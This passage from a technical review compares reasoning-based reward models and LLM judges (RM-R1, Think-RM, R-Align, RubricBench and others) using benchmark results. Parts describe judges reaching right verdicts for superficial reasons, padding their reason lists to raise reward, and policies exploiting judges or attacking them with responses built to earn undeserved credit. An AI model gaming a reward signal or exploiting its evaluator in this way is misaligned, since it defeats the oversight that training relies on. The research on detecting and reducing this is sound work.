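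The training curves for the 14-billion-parameter model are better evidence for distillation. Without it, the judge's reasoning chains grew steadily longer, but its reward fell sharply near the end of training, whereas the reward rose smoothly throughout with distillation. This is a good practical reason to start from distilled examples, though a developer could also keep a version saved before the drop. The problem isn't universal, since J1 did well without a distilled start.

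RewardBench may be a poor test of the template's effect. Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B model on the same pairs to name the better response without reasoning. That model scored 90.9% on RewardBench, so it gained 5.1 of the 5.6 points without writing any reasoning.

The gap was larger on the other two benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the answer-only judge scored 75.4% and RM-R1 scored 79.1%. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in more than 49 everyday scenarios, the answer-only judge scored 65.9% and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. Across all three benchmarks, the answer-only judge averaged 77.4% and RM-R1 averaged 81.2%. The researchers ran the step-by-step ablation only on the benchmark where reasoning mattered least, so the template could be worth more or less than 1.3 points on RMB.

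The two judges in that comparison also differed in training method, because the answer-only judge learned by supervised training. A cleaner test used supervised training for both judges, on only the distillation examples. The judge that learned only the verdicts averaged 76.6%, and the one that also learned the reasoning averaged 79.2%. Three quarters of that difference came from RMB. Some of the benefit may come from imitating stronger models, since each written chain of reasoning contains far more to learn from than a single-letter verdict.

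### Think-RM's long reasoning without a template

*Think-RM* prescribes no order of steps. Its recipe concerns the length of the reasoning:

1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes ten long chains about each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of 10,000 human comparisons.
2. The researchers drop every pair for which no chain matches the human label, which leaves about 6,000.
3. For each remaining pair, they keep the longest correct chain and fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it.
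4. The judge then trains with GRPO on a reward that depends only on the verdict.

The prompt still lists six criteria: the five qualities rated in the HelpSteer datasets, plus safety. "Free-form" therefore describes the order and length of the reasoning. The judge does not have to generate its own criteria for a good response.

In one example, the judge compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. Its reasoning first favours response B because A breaks off early. It then returns to the sauces, identifies that B uses ordinary soy sauce instead of the sweet soy sauce the dish calls for, and becomes less favourable to B. A judge working through a fixed list can also catch this error, but it has less opportunity to revisit a point it has already settled.

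Think-RM scored 75.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.3% for a scalar model trained on the same pairs. Two other judges learned to write short explanations first. The one trained on human explanations of about 100 tokens scored 67.8%, and the one trained on QwQ's explanations of about 400 tokens scored 67.5%. The researchers put the gain at 8%. Think-RM's lead over the three other models ranges from 6.8 to 7.6 percentage points.

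The comparison with QwQ's short explanations is unusually well controlled before reinforcement learning, because both judges started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same pairs, with text written by QwQ. The judge trained on QwQ's long private reasoning scored 75.2%, compared with 67.5% for the judge trained on the brief explanations QwQ gave afterwards. Sampling 16 short explanations and taking a vote raised the second judge's score only to 68.6% and used about 6,300 tokens per verdict, while Think-RM used 1,800 after reinforcement learning.

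Most of Think-RM's advantage over the scalar model was in maths, where it scored 72.3% compared with 59.5%. In code, Think-RM scored 54.7% and the scalar model 53.9%, both barely better than guessing. On HelpSteer3's human preferences, which include more difficult and varied examples than the training data, Think-RM led by only 1.4 points.

Reinforcement learning barely changed accuracy on RM-Bench (75.2% before, 75.1% after), but it shortened the reasoning chains from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. It also raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset from 74.9% to 81.5%, so the judge seems to have learned these annotators' preferences and cut some padding from its reasoning. This is almost the reverse of RM-R1's ablation, in which distillation seemed to add only a small final improvement. An 8B model probably has more to learn from a strong teacher than a 32B model does, and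 here distillation came before reinforcement learning.

Training on the longest correct chains instead of the shortest improved accuracy on every benchmark, but also made the output longer. Huang's team had found the opposite effect on accuracy with Think-J, perhaps because its 707 distilled examples were too few to learn long reasoning from. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Why the two papers' scores don't settle it

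Most of the gap between Think-RM's 75.1% on RM-Bench and the 70.2% that RM-R1's template achieved with a 7B model comes from how the scores are averaged. RM-R1 gives the benchmark's four domains equal weight, while Think-RM weights them by number of prompts, which favours safety and maths, its two best domains. With equal weights, Think-RM scores 71.2%, and its lead over its own scalar baseline shrinks from 6.8 points to 5.5.

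The remaining one-point difference could have many causes. Think-RM and RM-R1 used different base models and teachers. Think-RM was trained on 6,000 pairs of general conversation, and RM-R1 on about 72,000 pairs, two thirds of them maths, code or other reasoning.

The RM-R1 paper contains a better comparison, though the paper doesn't present it as one. The RM-R1 judges built from models that could already reason received a plain prompt to evaluate the two responses and end with a verdict, without task classes or criteria. Their reinforcement learning used the same preference datasets. The table shows accuracy with the template first, then with the plain prompt.

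| Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.2 / 80.1 | 70.2 / 72.4 | 66.4 / 55.1 |
| 14B | 88.2 / 88.9 | 76.1 / 81.5 | 69.2 / 68.5 |
| 32B | 91.4 / 90.9 | 79.1 / 83.9 | 73.0 / 69.8 |

The free-form judges scored higher on RM-Bench at every size, and the templated judges scored higher on RMB. At 32B, the free-form judge scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's maths and 74.1% on its code, while the templated judge scored 80.2% and 66.8%. The templated judge led by about a point on chat. Its advantage on RMB came mostly from harmlessness, where it led by 3.8 points when choosing between two responses and by 6.4 when picking the best of several. It led by less than 2 points on helpfulness in both formats.

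The free-form judges started out much stronger in maths because DeepSeek had already trained their base models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning tasks. The table therefore compares two complete methods that differ in more than the prompt. It does show that a judge that already reasons well can do without a template on problems that have a right answer.

Free-form judges also need a high token limit. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the 14B free-form judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy over the three benchmarks improved as the limit rose. A developer who must keep each verdict to a few hundred tokens loses much of this design's benefit.

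### How good are the criteria that models write?

A template that starts with criteria can only be as good as those criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* before training their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM. They gave GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B lists of "principles", which are criteria specific to one question.

GPT-4o scored 76.1% on RewardBench's harder chat subset without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Gemma improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. The researchers then kept only those of GPT-4o's principles that had led it to the correct verdict. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. Selecting principles this way requires already knowing the correct verdict, which a judge in use would not, so the last two figures show roughly what better principles could achieve.

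DeepSeek-GRM learns to write better principles for judging responses. It reads one or more responses together, writes the principles, critiques the responses and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the best response the highest score, but does not directly reward the principles.

The 27B version averaged 69.9% over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE when it wrote principles, and 67.5% when it did not. With eight sampled judgments per question, it averaged 70.6% with principles and 68.0% without, so sampling more did not make up for leaving the principles out. This is the clearest evidence that writing principles helps a trained judge, by about two and a half points.

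Generating principles did not remove DeepSeek-GRM's need to work out the answer. It scored 59.8% on PPE's correctness questions, compared with 66.7% for a scalar model with the same base and compatible training data. On RMB, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher than the scalar model, 69.0% to 57.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the full DeepSeek-R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than a smaller model fine-tuned to write principles and critiques, and they conclude that long reasoning doesn't help general judging much. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the test was small and DeepSeek-R1 had not been trained as a judge. Long reasoning helped considerably in Think-RM, which did have such training.

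For some training examples, they put the right answer in the prompt and had the model write a critique to match. They found that these critiques sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The chains that o3 rewrote for RM-R1 came from a similar procedure and may have the same weakness.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' criteria fall short of people's. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, and experts wrote a rubric for each pair, a checklist of usually four to six yes-or-no items. The experts saw only the user's request, not the responses, so they could not tailor the rubric to the better one. Seven language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

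Average accuracy was about 50% with no rubric, 56% with the model's own rubric and 83% with the human one. Self-written rubrics raised accuracy by 19 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, but by only 1.6 to 6.5 points for the other six models. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them with its own rubric, scored 60.4% that way and 82.5% with the human rubric.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. The researchers kept pairs whose worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which judge models had made reasoning errors. Models will do badly on these pairs, and the gap would surely be smaller on ordinary traffic. The judges with no rubric also gave their verdicts without reasoning, so the six-point gain could come from reasoning of any kind. The comparison between two sources of rubrics is still sound because only the source changed.

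Models tend to write plenty of criteria but miss the important ones. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human rubric items, and more than half of what they wrote matched no human item. In one example, a user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries in all cases, which isn't realistic. The human checklist required the response to state this and define what it would support, but the model's checklist required a particular parsing library, so the honest response failed and one that falsely claimed to handle everything passed.

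More computation didn't improve accuracy when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own rubrics. It scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two items from the human checklists, far above its best score with rubrics it wrote itself.

Even with its structured template, RM-R1's 32B judge scored 44.6% on RubricBench, below several scalar models. Training on verdicts had taught it to write rubrics that work on ordinary preference pairs, but RubricBench's pairs were chosen so that the usual ways of judging fail.

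A judge can also fail to apply good criteria. Even with human checklists, accuracy reached only about 85%. In one case, the checklist required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one, but still chose B for its better explanation. RM-R1's chat steps allow the same failure, because the judge sets its own weights and can then ignore them.

### Binding the verdict to the criteria

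Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, take the final decision away from the judge. Their judge, an ordinary language model with no extra training, lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and compares the responses on each criterion with a score from −2 to 2. Software then computes the result:

overall preference = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weights

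This example applies RM-R1's weights for the sickle-cell question to invented scores, where positive numbers favour response B. If B is slightly more accurate (+1), A is slightly more comprehensive (−1), B is slightly clearer (+1) and they tie on helpfulness (0), the result is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3, and B wins. The weaker judge had no criterion for accuracy. With its weights, a tie on relevance and the same scores for comprehensiveness and clarity give 0 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0, so neither response wins. The calculation guarantees that the verdict follows the judge's rubric, but it can't add a criterion that the judge left out.

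The most useful result from this system is that the judge was more accurate when it saw the responses before writing its criteria. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the full method reached 90.7% accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 86.2% when the judge wrote its criteria from the user's request alone. Skipping the step of listing differences first lowered accuracy to 88.9%. RubricBench's experts wrote excellent checklists without seeing the responses, but a model apparently needs to see the responses to notice what matters. The general instructions for writing rubrics mattered even more. Jia and colleagues had refined theirs by testing versions on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and reverting to the first draft cut accuracy to 85.4%.

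The study omits the obvious control, Qwen3-235B judging the same pairs with free-form reasoning, so it shows that some templates are much better than others but not that a template is needed. The closest comparison is between the rubric system and a scalar model, both built on Qwen3-8B. The rubric system averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks and the scalar model 77.6%. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench 2 and on Chinese human preferences, and the rubric system scored higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

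### Checking the fields and leaving the reasoning free

A judge that sees the responses before writing its criteria can settle on a winner for superficial reasons and then write criteria that favor it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a Qwen3 judge that writes criteria, gives a verdict on each and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the overall verdict raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%. Over the same training, the judge's scorecards looked as orderly as before, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, measured against references that another model had built from human feedback.

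*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines free-form reasoning with a structured template. Its judge scores answers to questions about images against a rubric written in advance by stronger models. For each criterion, the judge writes free-form reasoning, then fills in a field that a program can check. The training reward depends only on the checkable fields and valid formatting, not on the reasoning.

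If a field's criterion has a definite answer, such as a time shown on a clock, the judge copies the response's answer into the field and a program compares it with the correct value. The judge isn't given that value, so it can't copy it by mistake. If the criterion needs interpretation, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

Rewarding each field also makes better use of the training examples. If a rubric has three criteria and the judge gets two right, it receives two thirds of the content reward. A group of sampled chains then provides a training signal whenever the chains differ in how many fields they get right, so fewer groups are wasted than when the reward depends on a single verdict.

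Before training, the judge scored 71.7% of criteria correctly. Supervised training raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 95.0%. The share of responses with every criterion scored correctly rose from 51.9% to 85.5% and then 87.3%. Supervised training produced most of the improvement, partly by teaching the format, since the untrained model often chose the wrong kind of check. The correct scores came from a vote among stronger models, so these figures measure agreement with those models.

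The researchers also tested the judge on 1,000 responses designed to earn undeserved credit. It wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of criteria when the response had no final answer, and on 18.0% when the response was an outright attack on the judge. Without the checking program, those rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%, even though accuracy on normal responses stayed at about 95%. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed the extra errors, which a policy would learn to exploit during training.

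Yu and colleagues don't compare their judge with one that must also reason in a fixed order, so we can only guess that the freedom helps. Their design avoids the weakness that RubricBench exposed, but only because stronger models write the rubrics. This is feasible when the training questions are known in advance, but much less so for a judge that must handle any request.

### Matching the design to the task

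The closest to a direct comparison in 2026 is a set of results that Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected for five judges built on Qwen3-8B. JudgeLRM reasons freely, and the other four write criteria first. STEP-GRM, the researchers' own judge, has extra training on its criteria.

| Judge | RewardBench harder chat | RewardBench maths and code | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
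| JudgeLRM (free-form) | 60.5 | 93.7 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| RubricRM | 76.2 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 59.2 |
| RubricARM | 81.0 | 82.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 63.4 |
| RubricARROW | 81.1 | 79.1 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| STEP-GRM | 84.8 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

The judges share a base model but differ in training data and methods, so no single gap can be attributed to the template. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because the free-form judge leads every rubric judge by at least 13 points on RM-Bench's maths and trails every one by at least 15 on harder chat. RM-R1's two families of judges show the same split, though the gap on chat is much smaller.

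For maths, the evidence favours long free-form reasoning, or a template that only requires the model to solve the problem first. Criteria such as "clarity" and "completeness" add little when one response is wrong, and RM-R1's ablation suggests that they can make judgements worse. The evidence for code is less clear. Free-form reasoning beat the template within RM-R1, but RubricARROW scores slightly higher than JudgeLRM in the table above.

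For chat and instruction-following, the evidence better supports using criteria. Think-RM is a partial exception. Its free-form judge gained 11 points over its scalar baseline on harder chat, but its prompt listed the qualities to consider. Neither design has shown more than a modest gain on ordinary human preferences.

Generic criteria may provide much of the benefit of a rubric. *ARES* (2026) compares policies trained on rewards from three kinds of judge. Policies averaged 49.5 with a judge that gave an overall score without a rubric, 51.8 with one fixed list of criteria for all questions, and 52.7 with a rubric for each question, though none of the three judges was best on every benchmark. The fixed list gave most of the gain and takes far less work to write and check. However, a rubric doesn't make a weak judge safe to train against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable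 LLM Post-Training*, rubrics from a stronger judge made non-reasoning judges more accurate, but policies still learned to exploit those judges.

Developers should be most reluctant to let a judge choose its own criteria when it evaluates safety. On RubricBench's safety pairs, judges using their own rubrics scored between 25% and 39%, while those using human rubrics scored between 89% and 95%. Unlike most of the models' rubrics, the human rubrics specified when a response should refuse. The 4B judge that beat its thinking-mode counterpart on safety also used a rubric written by researchers.

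## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Outcome rewards can improve a judge's verdicts while its reasons get worse, as happened to the Qwen3 judge whose scorecards became less accurate. A developer can try to prevent this by rewarding good reasons too, but preference labels show only which response was preferred, so the developer needs another way to tell which reasons are good.

### Why a right verdict can hide bad reasons

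A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so a shortcut can earn almost as much reward as careful checking. Suppose checking gives the right verdict on 80% of pairs, and always choosing the longer response gives the right verdict on 70%. If a right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, checking averages 0.8 and the shortcut averages 0.7. Training then favours checking only slightly, and checking is much harder to learn.

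*Spurious correctness* means reaching a correct verdict for wrong or superficial reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response sympathises and offers gentle advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly picks the first response, but does so because of its bullet points. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

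*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method called RM-NLHF, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with flawed reasoning. On maths problems, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3's preference pairs, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the annotators' main points, so some of these critiques may have been valid but different.

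*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls the problem "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term means a model hides its real aims to get through training. Nothing in the paper's experiments suggests that the judges were hiding anything. They gave poor reasons openly, and the outcome reward did not depend on those reasons.

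### Matching a judge's reasons to people's

The Qwen team's method uses the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote alongside their preferences:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' explanations into single points and drops vague, repeated or contradictory ones.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores how fully each human reason appears in the judge's list, from 0 to 1.
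4. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't earn credit for several.

In one test, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotators listed four faults: response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while response B left out the idea of playing "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B, but o3 identified three of the four faults and o3-mini identified none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

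Wang and colleagues define a judge's *rationale consistency* as the average share of human reasons that it recovers. They compared 19 models on 1,000 HelpSteer3 examples, with each model giving the same number of reasons. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency.

For training, they use average precision, a measure from search engine research that rewards a judge for listing the matching reasons early. At each place k that holds a match, precision is the share of the first k reasons that match. The full reward is:

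reward = (sum of the precisions at matching places / number of human reasons) × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so the reward for a wrong verdict is 0. Suppose the verdict is correct, there are four human reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons were the matches instead, the reward would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

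This reward also lets the judge learn from groups of chains that all reach the right verdict, because chains with better reasons get a higher reward.

The formula has two weaknesses. A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict, so a model can lose the reward for good judgement because the human list of reasons is incomplete. Extra reasons at the end of the model's list can raise the reward but never lower it, which encourages padding.

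### What the combined reward changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, one of each size with the combined reward and one with the outcome reward alone, keeping everything else the same. With the combined reward, the 30B judge's accuracy was 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench and 87.1% instead of 84.9% on RM-Bench. The 14B judge's accuracy was 79.1% instead of 70.0% on JudgeBench and 86.7% instead of 83.6% on RM-Bench.

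The RM-Bench gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them, but the JudgeBench gains are larger and appear at both model sizes. The 30B judge got 22 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right. Twelve of these were knowledge questions, eight were code, two were reasoning problems and none were maths. HelpSteer3's training data includes explanations of code errors, which may be why code improved so much.

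The judges' reasons changed more than their verdicts:

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Match with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, both methods earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts. With the outcome reward alone, though, the judge stopped citing specific evidence and increasingly made general claims, such as that one response was "more detailed", because these were an easier way to earn the same reward.

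The improvement from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 is partly expected, because the judge trained on explanations from the same dataset. The creative writing test is harder because different annotators wrote its reasons. On that test, the combined reward prevented the decline but barely improved on the untrained judge. The method also partly explains why one-sided praise nearly disappeared. GPT-5 was told to keep only points that identify a problem, so praise had little chance of matching anything.

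Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had already written, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict.

A less extreme option is to reward both the reasons and the verdict, and to give credit for good reasons even when the verdict is wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, tested this with an 8B judge that lists the differences between two responses before writing criteria. Adding the two rewards, which allows this credit, gave 74.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, and multiplying them gave 76.1%. RM-NLHF also did slightly worse when it rewarded reasons behind wrong verdicts. Its average across seven benchmarks fell by 0.6 points, from 63.4% to 62.8%. The 63.4% is calculated from the paper's individual scores, because the average it reports, 64.8%, is an arithmetic error.

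*RightDiff* also shows that judges pad their lists when doing so raises their reward. Its normal reward uses only as many of the judge's points as there are reference points. Without this limit, the average number of differences listed per pair rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

Wang and colleagues tested whether better reasons make a judge more useful by training a policy with each 30B judge and evaluating it on Arena-Hard 2.0. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% with the outcome-trained judge and 69.1% with the judge trained on both rewards. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals for 19.1% and 21.2% overlap, so only the creative writing result clearly favours the combined reward.

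### R-Align: right reasons as a condition

Lai and colleagues use a simpler reward. The judge receives 1 if its verdict is correct and its explanation contains the main reason in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Finding additional reasons or putting them in a better order doesn't increase the reward.

Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combines the annotators' comments into one explanation. Most of the other data has only labels, so Gemini is told which response is better and has to explain why. A grading model then identifies the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the judge found them. Lai and colleagues used Gemini as the grader in the final tests, but used GPT-OSS-120B during training because Gemini would have been too expensive.

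They report spurious correctness as a share of correct verdicts. The table gives accuracy first, then spurious correctness, both in per cent.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| Outcome reward | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| R-Align | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
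| Outcome reward | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
| R-Align | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

On HelpSteer3, the outcome reward raised the 14B judge's accuracy by 1.4 points but raised spurious correctness by 6.9 points. As a result, the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. With R-Align, that share was 54.0%.

Outcome training doesn't always make the reasons much worse. With the outcome reward, the 8B judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points on the other benchmarks. R-Align still reduced spurious correctness at both sizes, but it added less than a point of accuracy over the outcome reward, except for the 14B judge on RewardBench 2.

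*RightDiff* found a larger decline in a different judge. It trained the judge first on explanations from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning. With the outcome reward, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 10.8% to 22.5%. Multiplying the verdict reward by a reward for matching reasons gave 77.7% accuracy and 4.6% spurious correctness. The two studies measured reasons against different references, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

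### Thinking, non-thinking and specialised judges

Judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their reasons. Lai and colleagues found these rates with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader:

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 72.8 | 44.8 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 72.5 | 34.9 | 19.3 | 33.7 |
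| GPT-5 chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, with template | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, free-form | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
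| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces spurious correctness, but the DeepSeek-V3.2 results contradict this on all three benchmarks. This exception matters because only the Claude and DeepSeek rows compare the same model with thinking on and off, and thinking lowers spurious correctness for Claude but raises it for DeepSeek. The Qwen and GPT-5 rows each compare two separately trained models. Thinking may help a judge find the decisive reason, but the judge can also leave that reason out of its final explanation.

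The specialised judges did surprisingly badly. The Reward Reasoning Model was about as accurate as the small Qwen3 models, yet more than half its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with reasons that didn't match. It was trained only on verdicts, so the outcome reward is an obvious possible cause. But there are no figures for its starting model, which may already have given poor explanations. RM-R1 was also trained with an outcome reward, and the version with a template did much better than the free-form version. The template and the explanations it first learned from probably helped it state specific reasons.

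### Do better reasons lead to better policies?

Lai and colleagues used each of their six Qwen3 judges to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B as a policy. For each prompt, the policy received a reward if the judge preferred its response to one from another model. They then averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks covering maths, science, code, instruction-following and general conversation. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9.

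| Judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge with the outcome reward brought little or no benefit. Compared with an untrained judge, it lowered the policy's average score by 0.5 points at 8B and raised it by 0.3 at 14B, while R-Align raised it by 1.6 at 8B and 2.6 at 14B.

Training with the R-Align judge instead of the outcome-trained 8B judge raised the policy's score from 58.3 to 64.2 on one set of competition maths problems and from 47.4 to 51.5 on code, but lowered it from 30.3 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following. The policy had scored 32.0 on IFBench before training.

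RM-NLHF also compares two policies directly, one trained with its 7B judge and the other with an outcome-trained judge. Averaged over four graders on Arena-Hard 2.0, the first policy won 52% of comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest. It also gave shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the result. Its lead varied from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader to less than 6 with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5.

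Lai and colleagues argue that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts the quality of the policy. Across their judges, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons correlated with that score at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

These figures appear to come from seven judges. Six are the Qwen3 judges in the table, and the seventh is the 32B Reward Reasoning Model, whose policy collapsed during training even as its reward rose. This judge was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B but gave far worse reasons, so it strongly affects the correlations. Without it, the published scores give accuracy correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. The combined measure still predicts better, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92, but the gap is much smaller.

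Six or seven judges are too few to show that accuracy is a poor predictor in general, especially when six come from the same model family. The Reward Reasoning Model also differs from the others in size, base model and training, any of which could have contributed to the collapse. The collapse is still a warning that two judges with almost the same benchmark accuracy can train very different policies.

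### Who writes and grades the reference reasons?

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote R-Align's reference explanations and graded the judges against them. Unsurprisingly, Gemini had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, from 1.6% to 5.6%. The R-Align judges had also trained on Gemini's references, so part of their improvement may come from learning to explain verdicts as Gemini does.

To check the grader, Lai and colleagues had people assess 53 explanations by Qwen3-14B. Gemini's decisions closely matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. The people used the same references as Gemini, so the check shows that Gemini can match reasons but doesn't test whether the references contain the right ones.

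The references for PPE are the most doubtful. When Gemini judged those pairs without seeing the label, its verdict differed from the label 37% of the time, but the references it wrote had to justify the label. Some must justify choices that Gemini would not have made, and the annotator's reasons may have been quite different from the ones Gemini gave.

The policies' maths and code results are less open to this objection because they don't depend on Gemini's view of a good explanation. However, the R-Align judge received information from a stronger model that the outcome-trained judge did not. A fairer test would first train both judges to imitate Gemini's explanations, then compare the two rewards. *RightDiff* comes closer to this test, since both of its judges started from the same supervised training on a stronger model's explanations.

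Wang and colleagues have a better source, because their references come from human annotators. Two graders, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave the judges almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). Rankings on the creative writing examples, which used different annotators, were similar to those on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The measurements are therefore fairly stable, but this agreement doesn't show that the graders' shared list of human reasons is complete.

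### Several good reasons for one verdict

One response can be better than another because it is more accurate, more complete and easier to follow. An annotator might mention only accuracy. A judge that mentions completeness and clarity would then get no credit, even though its reasons are valid.

Lai and colleagues accept that this could happen but argue that it rarely does. They point out that strong models have low spurious correctness, which suggests that most pairs have a decisive reason that careful judges agree on. The results for GPT-5 and Claude support this, since neither model wrote the references. Even so, with thinking on, about one in eight of their correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 failed the check, and some of the explanations for those verdicts may have been sound.

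Their defence works less well for the Qwen team's reward, which asks the judge to recover the whole list of human reasons. The best models recover only about 40% of it. This could mean that the models judge poorly, or that annotators choose somewhat arbitrarily which points to mention. If several annotators separately listed reasons for the same pairs, comparing their lists would show how well people score.

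A more lenient reward avoids some of the damage. RM-NLHF gives any correct verdict a reward of 1 and adds a bonus if the reasons match. A judge that reaches the correct verdict for valid but unusual reasons misses the bonus but still scores higher than one with the wrong verdict.

### Preference data without written reasons

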